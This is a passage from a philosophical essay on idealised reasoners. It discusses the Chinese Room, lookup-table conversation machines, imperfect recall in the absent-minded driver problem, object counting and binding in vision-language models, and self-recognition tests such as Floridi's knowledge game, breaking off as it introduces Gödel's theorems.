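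This answer needs a man with an enormous memory. It also assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, nothing inside him does either, an assumption unrelated to memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to it. Jack Copeland points out that part of our brain may solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although we couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole and Ned Block think that the memorised program would produce something like a second person in the same head. If somebody asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the answers would not be his own and would reflect none of his memories or opinions.

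Searle had considered a version of this. He says the part of him that understands English knows that the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He argues that insisting the Chinese part must understand because its answers are right begs the question. That is a fair complaint against anyone who relies on the answers alone, but it doesn't show that the Chinese part fails to understand, because the man's ignorance of Chinese is evidence only about the man.

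Memorising the rulebook may add less to the argument than it seems to. Suppose the man's memory were slightly less than perfect, so he memorised all but one page and carried that page in his pocket. Part of the system would again be outside him, and the systems reply would apply as before. But it's hard to believe that whether anything understands Chinese could depend on where one page is kept.

### The Summation Room

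Searle says little about what the rulebook contains. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2009), Levesque argues that everything depends on its contents. He replaces Chinese with arithmetic, where we know what a rulebook could look like. A person who can't add sits in a room, receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and must hand back the total.

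One book that would work lists all the answers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and after the twentieth number finds the total written there. Someone who used this book, or memorised it, would produce correct sums without adding.

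But the book would need (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10<sup>100</sup>, so every atom would have to store 10<sup>100</sup> answers. A more usual estimate for the observable universe is 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, which makes the problem worse. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their total, so one could sort them and list each combination only once, but that would still leave about 4 × 10<sup>181</sup> entries. If the book covered only 10<sup>20</sup> of the possible lists, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen one would be 1 in 10<sup>180</sup>.

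A pamphlet would also work. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures. The person looks up the sum of two digits, uses these look-ups to add a digit to a three-digit number, repeats this down a column of twenty digits, and works through the ten columns from right to left, carrying as needed. Adding the whole list takes 600 look-ups. A person can easily memorise the pamphlet, and Levesque argues that anyone who does has learned to add.

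Levesque also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10<sup>20</sup> entries and was at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. Someone who used it repeatedly to total twenty numbers, keeping track of what to carry, would still be adding, only in larger chunks than usual. Using it once to find the sum of two numbers would not count as adding, because a single look-up doesn't suggest a method for longer lists. A person can therefore get the right answers to small tasks without being able to add, but the only feasible book for large tasks contains a method. Because an unrestricted conversation is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers, Levesque infers that a working rulebook for Chinese would also have to contain a method, and that anyone who memorised it would have learned Chinese.

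The argument rules out a rulebook that merely lists answers, but Searle never said that his did, and he allows it to contain any formal program. Knowing how to add, in Levesque's sense, also requires rather little. Levesque admits that the person with the pamphlet may never have heard of addition, and that the procedures would work equally well with unfamiliar signs in place of the digits. Similarly, Bob may speak Alice's first language without knowing that it is her first. Searle could accept all of this. The man who memorises the Chinese rulebook would then know how to hold a conversation in Chinese but, as Searle said, would have no idea what it was about.

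### Block's conversation table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. A Turing test lasts a fixed time, say an hour, and people can type only finitely many different exchanges in that time. Suppose a large team of programmers lists every exchange in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. Each time the interrogator replies, the machine does the same with the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up.

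This machine could respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it in. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are really theirs. Block mentions that a person who understands only English could do what the machine does by memorising responses in Chinese.

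Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's. He says that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, and argues only against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. If the table could exist and would not be intelligent, then how a system produces its responses must also matter.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates the table's size. If the interrogator may type up to 500 characters at a time, there are about 7 × 10<sup>988</sup> possible inputs. Most are gibberish, so McDermott restricts the interrogator to the 10,000 most common words plus a few invented ones, which leaves about 10<sup>367</sup>. For comparison, the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>185</sup> cubes one Planck length across, a length far smaller than any particle.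 A conversation of 50 exchanges needs (10<sup>367</sup>)<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>18,350</sup>, entries. McDermott prints 10<sup>17,500</sup>, apparently an arithmetical slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.

Block knew of the problem and suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so a table of any size could fit inside a head. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that a table too big to exist counts against Turing only if he meant to *define* thinking, because a definition has to hold in every possible world, including those with room for the table. If Turing meant only that anything that passes the test in our world can think, a machine that can't exist in our world is no counterexample.

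McDermott calls the table impossible, but also argues that it might be intelligent. He imagines a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers routinely use automatic tools that rewrite a program to run faster without changing what it does, for instance by replacing a repeated step with several copies of it. McDermott shows that a long series of such rewrites could turn the Aunt Bertha program into Block's table. Each rewrite preserves the program's behaviour, and none seems a plausible point at which its intelligence would vanish.

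Something may change along the way even without a sharp boundary, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time. A more serious difficulty is that, to replace a stretch of the program with a ready-made reply, the rewriting tool has to work out what the program would say to each possible input. If the program thinks when it works out a reply, the thinking presumably takes place while the tool is building the table, and the table only stores the results. McDermott applies the same reasoning to human programmers. He disqualifies a table that actors have filled with their own responses, because it only passes on their thoughts after a delay.

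*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One difference in behaviour is that the table has no more replies when the hour is over, while Aunt Bertha can go on talking.

### Is it enough that something is possible in principle?

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, warns that thought experiments often combine a fantastic assumption with premises that hold only in the ordinary world. Neal accepts the systems reply and uses the memorised rulebook as an extreme example. Stevan Harnad, defending Searle, had mocked the idea that "memorizing and manipulating very many meaningless symbols" could create a second mind in Searle's head, and added in a seminar that the psychiatric literature on multiple personalities records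 no such case. Neal replies that people can carry out only programs of a few pages, for a few hundred steps, whereas any program able to converse in Chinese would probably need a computer at least a billion times faster than a person working by hand, with at least a billion times the memory. Psychiatrists have never met anyone with such abilities, so their records are no evidence of what such a person's head might contain.

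Language models now provide a rulebook of known size. Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested earlier on keeping a running total, converses fluently in Chinese and consists of about 32 billion numbers, far too few to be a table of conversations. Memorising them at one a second, without sleep, would take about a thousand years. The model uses nearly all of them in multiplications and additions to choose each word or part of a word, so a man who did one multiplication a second would need roughly another thousand years for each choice. For comparison, Rajveer Meena took over nine hours to recite 70,000 digits of pi from memory in 2015.

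Searle's defenders can reply that none of this matters, because strong AI, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is a claim about *any* system that runs the program. A single possible system that ran the program without understanding would refute the claim, however slow or unlikely the system. Similarly, nobody rejects theorems about Turing machines because the machines have endless tapes.

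This reply is correct as far as it goes, but Searle needs a case in which a man runs the program and nothing in him understands Chinese. The reply establishes only that a man could run the program "in principle". The claim that nothing in him would understand rests on our judgement of what such a man would be like, and our experience is limited to people who memorise poems and telephone numbers. Imagining oneself in his place doesn't help much, because no one can imagine a thousand years of multiplication for each word, and people picture a man with a large phrasebook instead. Neal's warning therefore weakens the answer to the systems reply, although it does not show that the system *would* understand.

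The conclusions in this debate depend on size and speed to different degrees. Levesque's depends entirely on size, because if the table of 10<sup>200</sup> sums could exist, a person could total the twenty numbers without adding. Block's conclusion about the concept of intelligence doesn't depend on size, provided that the table is conceivable. But it doesn't show that a real machine might pass a long, unrestricted test by looking up answers, since no such table would fit in the universe. Searle's claim that the man himself understands no Chinese depends on neither, and holds just as well for a man who keeps the book open on his desk. Speed does matter to the claim that he could pass for a native speaker, because he could take a thousand years to produce a word.

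### Finding what the memory holds

Even a reasoner with unlimited storage that never lost anything would not have everything it knew at its disposal. People can think about only a handful of things at once, and they can draw conclusions only from the beliefs they are thinking about. Their other beliefs stay inactive until something brings them to mind. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that philosophers tacitly assume that all of a reasoner's knowledge is available to it. In W. V. Quine's influential picture, for instance, a person's beliefs form a web, and a change in one belief leads to suitable adjustments in the rest.

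Cherniak describes a man called Smith who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. Smith isn't suicidal, and he knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. This knowledge is still in his memory, but because he wants light, he thinks of the match as a source of light and doesn't recall what he knows about sources of fire. Something similar may have delayed the discovery of penicillin. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming's discovery, many microbiologists knew that mould leaves clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing there. They seem to have filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory, and didn't put the two together.

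A better memory would not prevent lapses like Smith's. Cherniak points out that someone who remembered everything would have *more* trouble finding any particular item, because there would be more to search. A reasoner that cannot search its whole memory in time has to sort it into compartments and look in the likeliest one. Compartments that are too large take too long to search, but if they are too small, the reasoner will often look in the wrong one and miss connections between items in different compartments. Such a reasoner therefore has to accept some lapses to be able to recall anything useful at all. Ruling them out by stipulation means assuming unlimited search as well as unlimited storage and perfect retention, and the man with the memorised rulebook needs all three.

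### The absent-minded driver

A case with almost nothing to store or search helps show what forgetting does by itself. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described one in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second motorway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

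With a perfect memory he would simply take the second exit and get 4. Without one, he can't carry out that plan, because any rule he adopts has to apply to both exits. If he decides always to exit, he leaves at the first and gets 0. If he decides always to continue, he gets 1. But suppose he decides to continue with probability *p*, making a fresh random choice each time. He then takes the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

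$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, a third of what he would get with a perfect memory. Because he forgets, he can also do better by randomising than by following the best definite plan, which is never true of someone who acts alone and remembers everything.

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver may want to change his mind on the road. If he follows his best plan on 100 trips, he will reach the first exit 100 times and the second about 67 times. So when he is at an exit, he might think it 60 percent likely to be the first. If he now chooses a new probability of driving on for the whole trip, based on this belief, the best value is 1/3 instead of 2/3. He has learned nothing that he didn't expect in the bar, yet he seems to have a reason to abandon his plan.

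Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver at an exit can decide only what to do there, and must treat his choice at the other exit as given. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and so gives probability 0.6 to being at the first exit now and 0.4 to being at the second. If he is at the first exit and continues, his expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 overall, and exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. This resolves the puzzle convincingly, because the apparent reason to change came from assuming that one decision changes what he does at both exits.

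Real memories are rarely perfect or useless, so it is worth asking what happens in between. The following calculation is an original extension of the example and does not come from Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. Suppose that the driver recognises the second exit with probability *m*, and never mistakes the first exit for the second. When he recognises it, he takes it. When he recognises nothing, he continues with probability *p*. His expected payoff is then

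$$V(p) = p\bigl[4m + (1-m)(4-3p)\bigr] = 4p - 3(1-m)p^2.$$

If *m* is below 1/3, the best value of *p* is 2/(3(1 − *m*)), which yields 4/(3(1 − *m*)). Once *m* reaches 1/3, he should always continue unless he recognises the exit, which yields

$$V = 1 + 3m.$$

The payoff rises steadily to 4 as his memory improves. A driver who recognises the second exit 99 times in 100 can expect 3.97, so the conclusion about the value of a perfect memory is robust here. False recognitions would also lower his payoff. If he mistook the first exit for the second with probability *f*, and exited whenever he thought he recognised the second, his expected payoff would be (1 − *f*)(1 + 3*m*).

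### Forgetting without knowing it

The driver allows for his bad memory when he makes his plan. Now suppose he wrongly believes his memory is perfect. He intends to pass the first exit and take the second. When he reaches the second and doesn't recognise it, he concludes that it is the first and drives on. In the terms used earlier, this is an unnoticed error, and he may not discover it until he reaches the motel. He gets 4 when he recognises the exit and 1 when he doesn't, so his expected payoff is 1 + 3*m* whatever the value of *m*.

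| Chance of recognising the second exit | Best chance of continuing when he recognises nothing | Payoff if he knows about his memory | Payoff if he thinks it is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.48 | 1.30 |
| 33⅓% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 100% | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If the driver's memory is very bad, he loses up to a third of a point by not knowing about it. Once he recognises the exit at least a third of the time, he loses nothing, because a driver who knew about his memory would do the same.

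That reassuring result depends on the payoffs, because the loss from overrating one's memory depends less on how often one forgets than on the consequences of forgetting. Suppose the motel beyond the second exit is replaced by a collapsed bridge, worth −96, and the driver recognises the exit 90 percent of the time. If he trusts his memory, he gets 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 96 = −6 on average. If he knows about the defect, he should continue only 20 percent of the time when he recognises nothing. He then usually leaves at the dangerous first exit, but averages 0.4.

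### Programs that start again without their memories

People seldom forget whether they have just passed a motorway exit, but software routinely forgets this sort of thing. An operator can save a program's state, let the program run and then restore the saved state, which erases its memory of what it did in between. If a program for paying bills crashes and restarts from a copy saved that morning, it can't tell from its own memory whether it has already paid a particular bill. Two copies running at the same time are in a similar position if they share a goal but can't communicate. If each stood at one of the driver's exits, the arithmetic would be the same.

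Resetting a program can also make the driver's best plan impossible. McDermott notes that any program, like any physical system, will repeat a conversation exactly if someone returns it to its original state and gives it the same inputs. Random choices usually repeat too, because the reset also restores the random number generator. A driver reset between exits would therefore make the same choice at both. He would leave at the first exit or end up at the motel, but could never get home, and his expected payoff could not exceed 1. To get 4/3, he would need a source of chance that the reset did not affect, such as a coin.

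Finding a good plan is also harder for a forgetful agent. Game theorists say that an agent has *imperfect recall* if it forgets something it once knew or did. An agent with perfect recall that acts alone can find its best plan by starting from the possible endings and working backwards. When the agent forgets, its expected payoff becomes a polynomial in the probabilities it chooses, such as 4*p* − 3*p*² for the driver. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Emanuel Tewolde, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Paul Goldberg showed that with many such probabilities, finding the best plan is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding a plan that comes close to the best is also NP-hard.

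Often the easiest solution is to put the missing information where the agent will find it. With a numbered sign at each exit, the driver could get his payoff of 4 without a better memory. Similarly, banks attach a unique number to each payment and reject a second payment with that number, so a restarted program can safely try again. In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, each fresh copy of the model was given the previous move and the position of the disks, and needed no other history.

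## Accurate identification: telling objects apart, counting them and knowing which one is oneself

The forgetful driver has trouble partly because his memory fails and partly because he can't tell the two exits apart. Philosophers who give a reasoner perfect memory and perfect logic often also assume, without saying so, that it never mistakes one thing for another.

This assumption includes the ability to tell two objects apart and to recognise an object later as the same one. A teacher who sees identical twins side by side can tell that there are two of them, but may not know the next day which twin has come in late. Counting requires both abilities, as the example of the robot's bowl of marbles showed. Some puzzles also require a reasoner to know which of the things it perceives is itself.

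### Why Turing's clerk has a finite alphabet

In the paper that introduced his machine, Turing (1936) started from a person calculating with pencil and squared paper. He assumed that this person uses only finitely many symbols, because an infinite stock would include symbols "differing to an arbitrarily small extent". In a footnote, he treats a symbol as the inked part of a square, and measures the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. On this measure, any infinite collection contains symbols that are as close together as one likes.

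A cruder version of the argument needs only counting. Suppose the clerk can see whether each cell of a 100-by-100 grid is mostly inked or mostly blank, but no finer detail. He can then tell apart 2<sup>10,000</sup> patterns, or about 2 × 10<sup>3,010</sup>, so any larger set of symbols must include two that look the same to him.

Turing gave the same reason for allowing the clerk only finitely many states of mind. If there were infinitely many, some would be so close that the clerk would confuse them. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing asks the reader to compare 9999999999999999 with 999999999999999, which have sixteen and fifteen nines. If a very long paper referred back to Theorem 157767733443477, a reader looking for the theorem would have to check its number against the reference figure by figure, perhaps ticking off each figure in pencil so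 as not to count it twice.

These limits hardly restrict what the clerk can calculate. He can combine a few symbols into strings instead of using many different symbols, and make notes instead of having more states of mind. Turing imagined a clerk who stops after every step and forgets everything, but leaves himself a note on how to continue. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, points out that ordinary steps in arithmetic exceed such limits. Turing therefore had to break them down into smaller operations on symbols that stay within the limits.

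Turing's clerk never misreads a symbol. This is a mild idealisation, because people choose alphabets whose letters are easy to tell apart, just as engineers keep the "on" and "off" positions of a switch far apart. A real clerk sometimes reads a 1 as a 7, but one can measure how often this happens and write the figures more distinctly if it is too often. Marbles, faces and voices are harder to tell apart, because nobody designed them to be distinct.

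### Counting objects in pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can be used to test how well a system counts objects that are not already given to it as separate symbols. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes three such models that often failed to count between one and ten dots, polygons or realistic objects, which people can do without error. According to *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), studies consistently find that models become unreliable at around five objects. The models could be failing to recognise the objects, to represent how many there are, or to put the number into words.

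In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models pictures of one to nine separate objects on a white background. The four sets of 1,170 pictures covered each combination of same or different colours and same or different shapes. Accuracy ranged from 24 to 92 percent, depending on the model and the set. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right 92 percent of the time when the objects had one shape and various colours, but 67 percent when they had one colour and various shapes. The numbers to be counted were the same in both sets, so the difference came from how the objects looked.

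The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the true number from a model's internal activity. Most kinds of probe did this well, and almost perfectly for Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes could also read the true number earlier in processing than the number the model would give. This suggests that the models often represented the true number but gave a different one.

A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so El-Shangiti and colleagues also altered the activity of the smallest model. When they pushed it towards the pattern for the correct number, accuracy on one set rose from about 27 to 46 percent. Pushes in random directions gave no such benefit, and strong ones made the model less accurate. This shows that the activity they had found affects the answer. The method can't be used to improve a model's counting, because the researchers had to know the right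 answer to choose the push.

The researchers had more practical success with probes that predicted whether an answer was wrong. When a probe flagged an answer, they told the model that the answer was definitely wrong and asked again. This improved accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 15.6 at most, although in that best case challenging every answer worked just as well. The models therefore contained the information needed to catch many of their errors, but did not use it until someone intervened.

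Recognising objects and counting them are separate abilities. In *GroundCount* (2026), models were on average 15 percentage points less accurate at counting objects than at recognising them, and some small models counted correctly only 64 to 75 percent of the time. Counting is harder when a picture contains several types of object. *CountVideoBench* (2026) cites a test in which models counted simple shapes reliably when a picture contained only one type. It also cites evidence that CLIP, a widely used image-processing component, tends to favour a few common numbers whatever the objects are.

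These figures show that a system can converse fluently about a picture and still miscount five objects in it. Most of them come from models with a few billion parameters, so we can't use them to judge how accurately the strongest systems of late 2026 count.

### Matching properties to objects

A reasoner can also count objects correctly but get wrong which one has which property. For example, someone who registers only "red, blue, square, circle" can't tell a picture of a red square and a blue circle from a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the task of matching each property to its object the *binding problem*.

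Earlier work had found that language models give each object a kind of label that does not depend on the object's properties. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models use an object's position in the picture for this purpose, and traced binding errors to failures of this labelling. Such errors become more common in crowded scenes. In an example from *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), a model asked to describe the objects in one block of a visual puzzle combined parts from neighbouring blocks into a single object.

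In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined why this happens by having a model search for a target, such as a green T among green Ls and red Ts. The model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to each part of the picture, went mostly to wrong letters that shared the target's colour or shape. The model represents "green" and "T" separately and reuses those representations for other objects, so a green L partly matches a green T. People make similar errors when they only glimpse a scene, and avoid them by attending to one object at a time.

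The researchers then trained a model to count in two ways, using pictures of up to ten objects. One version gave the total immediately. The other first pointed to each object by writing down its position, colour and shape. On pictures of 11 to 15 objects, the version that answered immediately was never right, while the version that pointed still did well. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the first version had learned statistical patterns in the training pictures instead of learning to count. The contrast resembles Levesque's between a book of ready-made sums and a method for adding. Both versions struggled with photographs of real scenes, however, even when the number of objects was in the range they had trained on.

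Another model, Molmo-7B, already pointed to objects when it counted. Haputhanthri and colleagues shifted its attention partway through a count. When they moved it to a later object, the model carried on from there and skipped the objects in between. When they moved it back to an object the model had already counted, the model did not recount the ones that followed, but went on to objects it had not yet counted. The model was evidently keeping a record of what it had counted, which served the same purpose as Turing's pencil ticks or a second bowl for counted marbles.

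### Knowing which one is oneself

A reasoner can tell every object in a scene apart and still not know which of them it is. In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He knew all along that someone was spilling sugar, but he stopped to deal with his own bag only when he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for.

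Gordon Gallup's mirror test checks for something like this ability in animals. The experimenter marks an animal's head in a spot the animal can see only in a mirror, and watches whether it touches its own head. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out that a program could pass the test just because somebody had programmed it to, without recognising itself.

In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015), Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues describe a robot called Cogito. One of its rules is that if another agent twice makes the same movement as Cogito at the same time, that agent is Cogito's reflection. Cogito waves left, then right, sees the figure opposite do the same, and infers that the red mark on the figure's head is on its own head. The rule fails if another agent imitates Cogito well, because Cogito would mistake a mimic with a red mark for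 its reflection and wipe its own clean forehead.

Floridi (2005), in *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game*, proposed a harder test in response to Fred Dretske's question, "how do you know you are not a zombie?" A zombie here is an imagined being that behaves like a person but has no conscious experience. The test is a game, in four versions, in which players have to work out what state they are in from the information available, without looking inward.

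The first game is a classic logic puzzle. Three prisoners, A, B and C, know that there are three red fezzes and two blue ones. A guard puts a red fez on each of them, and each can see the others' fezzes but not his own. Asked the colour of his fez, A says he doesn't know. He would have known if B and C were both wearing blue, so at least one of them is wearing red. B then says he doesn't know either. If C were wearing blue, B would have known that his own fez was red. C therefore knows that his own fez is red, and would know it even if he were blind. Any reasoner that can draw these inferences will win, so the game does not distinguish people from robots or zombies.

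In the second version, the prisoners wear either ordinary boots or boots that crush their feet. Anything that can register the pressure knows which it is wearing. In the third, each prisoner drinks either water or something that makes him completely deaf. A prisoner who hears the guard's question can infer that he drank water, because a deaf prisoner would not have heard it. Floridi thought that people and zombies could make this inference but that the artificial agents of 2005 could not, and he expressly did not claim that machines never would. Chatbots can now explain this kind of reasoning, so his distinction between machines and zombies probably no longer holds.

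The fourth version is meant to separate people from zombies. Three of five tablets are harmless, and the other two make the taker unable to speak. A takes one and feels no different. When the guard asks which kind it was, A says "Heaven knows", hears himself say it, and realises that he could not have spoken if he had taken a muting tablet. He can then correct his answer. Floridi argues that to do this, A has to recognise that the one who spoke, the one who did not know and the one who took the tablet are all himself, which Floridi takes to require self-consciousness. He also argues that self-consciousness entails conscious experience, since nobody can be aware of being in a certain state unless there is something it is like to be in that state.

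Floridi admits that a group of zombies could win. If all three players speak, the last can count three voices and infer that all the tablets were harmless, without knowing which voice is his own. Floridi therefore applies the test only to the player who answers first.

### The test with three robots

Bringsjord argued in *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness* (2010) that logic-based AI could pass the fourth version. Five years later, he and his colleagues staged it with three Nao robots, small humanoid machines connected to a program that searches for logical proofs. It went as follows:

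1. The researchers programmed the robots to use the proof-finding program and to respond to a human tester.
2. The tester tapped each robot on the head in place of giving it a pill. Two of the robots were now muted, but none of them had been told which.
3. The tester asked, "Which pill did you receive?" Each robot tried to prove that it had not received a muting pill.
4. All three failed and tried to say "I don't know." Only one made a sound. It heard itself and added this fact to what it knew.
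5. It tried the proof again, succeeded, and announced, "Sorry, I know now!"

The proof is short. Let *D* stand for "I received a muting pill" and *S* for "I spoke afterwards". The robot knows that *D* rules out *S*, and it has just learned *S*:

$$D \rightarrow \neg S, \qquad S, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg D.$$

The difficult part is learning *S*. A microphone can detect only that *someone* said "I don't know." In a simulated version of the test, the researchers gave the robot the premise "I myself said 'I don't know'" in place of hearing and recognising its own voice. They acknowledge that, strictly, a robot could conclude only that the speaker was itself or something that sounded very like it. A human also had to ask the question a second time before the simulated robot tried the proof again. The robot did its own reasoning, but the researchers supplied the self-identification that Floridi's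 test is about.

The test also can't detect robots that take every voice they hear for their own. The robot that can speak would still pass. The two muted robots would wrongly conclude that they can speak, but they couldn't announce it. A robot that hears one voice and can't tell whose it is should put the chance that it was the speaker at only one in three. A fairer test would let the robots answer in a way that the pills don't affect, such as raising an arm.

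Several news reports said the robots had a degree of self-consciousness. REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, called this a "gross exaggeration". The robots needed only some well-known patterns of inference and a memory of what they had said. REINS argued that observing oneself may be necessary for self-consciousness but isn't sufficient, and that remembering one's own words is hardly the relevant kind of self-observation.

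Bringsjord agrees that the robots are not self-conscious. He holds that true self-consciousness requires conscious experience and that no machine can have it. He told Vice that the robots have "a logical and a mathematical correlate" of self-consciousness. Although the proof is a matter of logic, he said that the robots carrying it out sometimes failed even when the team had checked all of the code, and that the team could not always explain why.

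If Bringsjord is right, an agent without self-consciousness has won a game that only self-conscious agents were supposed to win. Floridi could reply, as he says when discussing the third version, that programmers can always build in the facts needed for one particular question, but that this is an "ad hoc and brittle trick". On this view, the robots won one game without having the general ability it was meant to test. That seems a fair description of these robots, but it makes the test much less decisive. Evidence of the ability would have to come from success at many unfamiliar games, and even then a critic could ask why the ability to recognise oneself must involve experience.

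### Marked foreheads

In the fez game, C's deduction depends on A and B reasoning well. If B had missed an inference, C could learn nothing about the fez from B's "I don't know". A related puzzle lets us calculate how much this matters. A and B can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and both know that at least one of them has a mark. B sees that A is marked. If B were unmarked, A would see this, deduce its own mark and say so. A stays silent, so B concludes that B is marked too.

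Now let A be a near-ideal reasoner. The calculations that follow are original and do not come from Floridi or from the literature on these puzzles. When A is in a position to deduce its own mark, it speaks with probability *r*, and otherwise it never speaks. B starts out thinking it equally likely that it is marked or unmarked. If B is marked, A will certainly be silent. If B is unmarked, A will be silent with probability 1 − *r*. After the silence, B's confidence that it is marked should therefore be

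$$P(\text{B is marked} \mid \text{A is silent}) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This equals 1 when *r* is 1, and about 0.91 when *r* is 0.9. With two agents, the conclusion is robust because a small failure rate lowers B's confidence only slightly.

Suppose that three ideal reasoners, A, B and C, are all marked. Each can see the others' marks but not its own, and all know that at least one of them is marked. In each of a series of rounds, any of them who has worked out that it is marked can say so. All three stay silent for two rounds and speak in the third. C reasons that if C were unmarked, A would see only B's mark. A would then infer from B's silence in the first round that A was marked too, and would speak in the second. A does not, so C must be marked. A and B reason the same way about themselves.

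Suppose instead that everyone knows *r* is slightly below 1, and that each agent speaks only when it is certain. B's silence in the first round might now be a lapse, so A could not be certain of its own mark even if C were unmarked. A therefore stays silent in the second round whether or not C is marked. C learns nothing from that silence, and its confidence stays at 50 percent for ever, even if *r* is 0.999999. The ideal solution needs *common knowledge* that everyone reasons perfectly, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Near-common knowledge is not enough when agents speak only if they are certain.

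The chain of reasoning works again if agents speak once they are 95 percent confident. If C were unmarked, A's confidence after the first round would be 1/(2 − *r*), which reaches 0.95 when

$$r \ge 2 - \frac{1}{0.95} = \frac{18}{19} \approx 0.947.$$

A and B would then both be ready to speak in the second round. If their lapses are independent, the chance that both stay silent is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, or less than 0.3 percent. When C hears nothing, it can be more than 99.7 percent confident that it is marked.

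| Chance of speaking when able to deduce one's mark (*r*) | Two agents: B's confidence after A's silence | Three agents who speak only when certain | Three agents who speak at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Solve the puzzle | Solve the puzzle |
| 99% | 99.0% | Stay silent | Solve the puzzle |
| 95% | 95.2% | Stay silent | Solve the puzzle |
| 90% | 90.9% | Stay silent | Stay silent |
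| 50% | 66.7% | Stay silent | Stay silent |

The last column assumes that an agent who misses a deduction never makes it later. If agents can try the deduction again in every round, less reliable ones can succeed by waiting. With *r* at 0.9, a second silent round would raise A's confidence to 99 percent in the case C imagines, and the agents would be ready to speak in the fourth round instead of the third. Waiting doesn't help agents who demand certainty, because no number of silent rounds rules out a lapse.

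A lower bar also leads to false announcements. Suppose only B is marked, and B fails to deduce it. A and C each see one mark and hear nothing. Without making any error in reasoning, each becomes at least 95 percent confident that it has a mark too, and will probably say so. With *r* at 0.95, this happens in about 5 percent of the cases where only one agent is marked.

Agents who wrongly believe that *r* is 1 stay silent for the first two rounds of the three-agent puzzle, then become certain and speak. When all three are marked, they are right because the case happens to suit their mistake, as it does for the driver who overrates his memory and still gets home. If only B were marked and B missed it, A and C would be just as certain, but they would be wrong.

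## Correct deduction: the Gödelian arguments

Three marked agents who speak only when certain can solve their puzzle only if they know that all of them reason perfectly. Lucas and Penrose similarly require a single mathematician to be certain that his own mathematics contains no contradiction. They argue that he can then see a truth that a given machine cannot prove, and therefore that no machine has the mathematical abilities of a human mind.

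### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931 Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems. The standard example of such a system, Peano arithmetic (PA), has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for mathematical induction. The theorems apply to PA and to every other formal system that contains enough arithmetic:

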